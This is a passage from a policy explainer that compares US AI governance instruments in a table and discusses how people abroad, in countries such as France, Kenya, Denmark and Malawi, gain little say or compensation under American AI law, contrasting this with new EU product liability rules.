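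| Disclosure laws | Makes danger harder to hide | State officials, and the public where reports are published | In force in California; New York and Illinois start in 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes retaliation riskier | Mostly employees who report through approved channels | Legal protection in California, with gaps for private evaluators |
| Federal frontier bills | Could block releases or add liability | Mainly the government; third parties too under the SAFE AI Act | None is law |
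| Competition law | Gives small firms more choice and can reduce the reward for being first | Competition authorities and injured businesses | Existing law applies, but the proposed AI charter system is only a framework |
| Profit sharing | Makes winning less valuable to the winner alone | Whoever the contract, shares or mission names | OpenAI dropped its profit cap; no major windfall clause appears to exist |

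### People outside the country

None of these instruments guarantees people abroad a say in the rules, continued access to a model or compensation for harm. Under the windfall clause, a company could pay everyone in the world, but only if it had signed the clause and made enormous profits.

Some foreigners benefit from American law. An author in France can receive money from Anthropic if someone registered the book's copyright in the United States in time. A safety test that California requires can also protect people in Kenya if the developer sells the same model there. But Kenyans have no say if California weakens the requirement, and a developer could limit some protections, such as those for children, to American users.

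Seeking compensation from an American developer is even harder for people abroad. State attorneys general sue mainly on behalf of their own residents. The people whose data criminals stole from Denmark's population registry could try to sue a developer in an American court, but they would have to show that its model contributed to the theft, and a judge could decide that the case belonged in Denmark. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would require foreign AI providers to register, which would help Americans sue companies abroad, but it offers no comparable help to foreigners who want to sue an American company.

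A large market can use its own laws to help people harmed by foreign AI products claim compensation. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, including AI. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person may be able to claim against its importer or representative in Europe. Malawi could pass the same law, but a developer that serves Malawians over the internet may have no importer, office or assets there for a court to reach.
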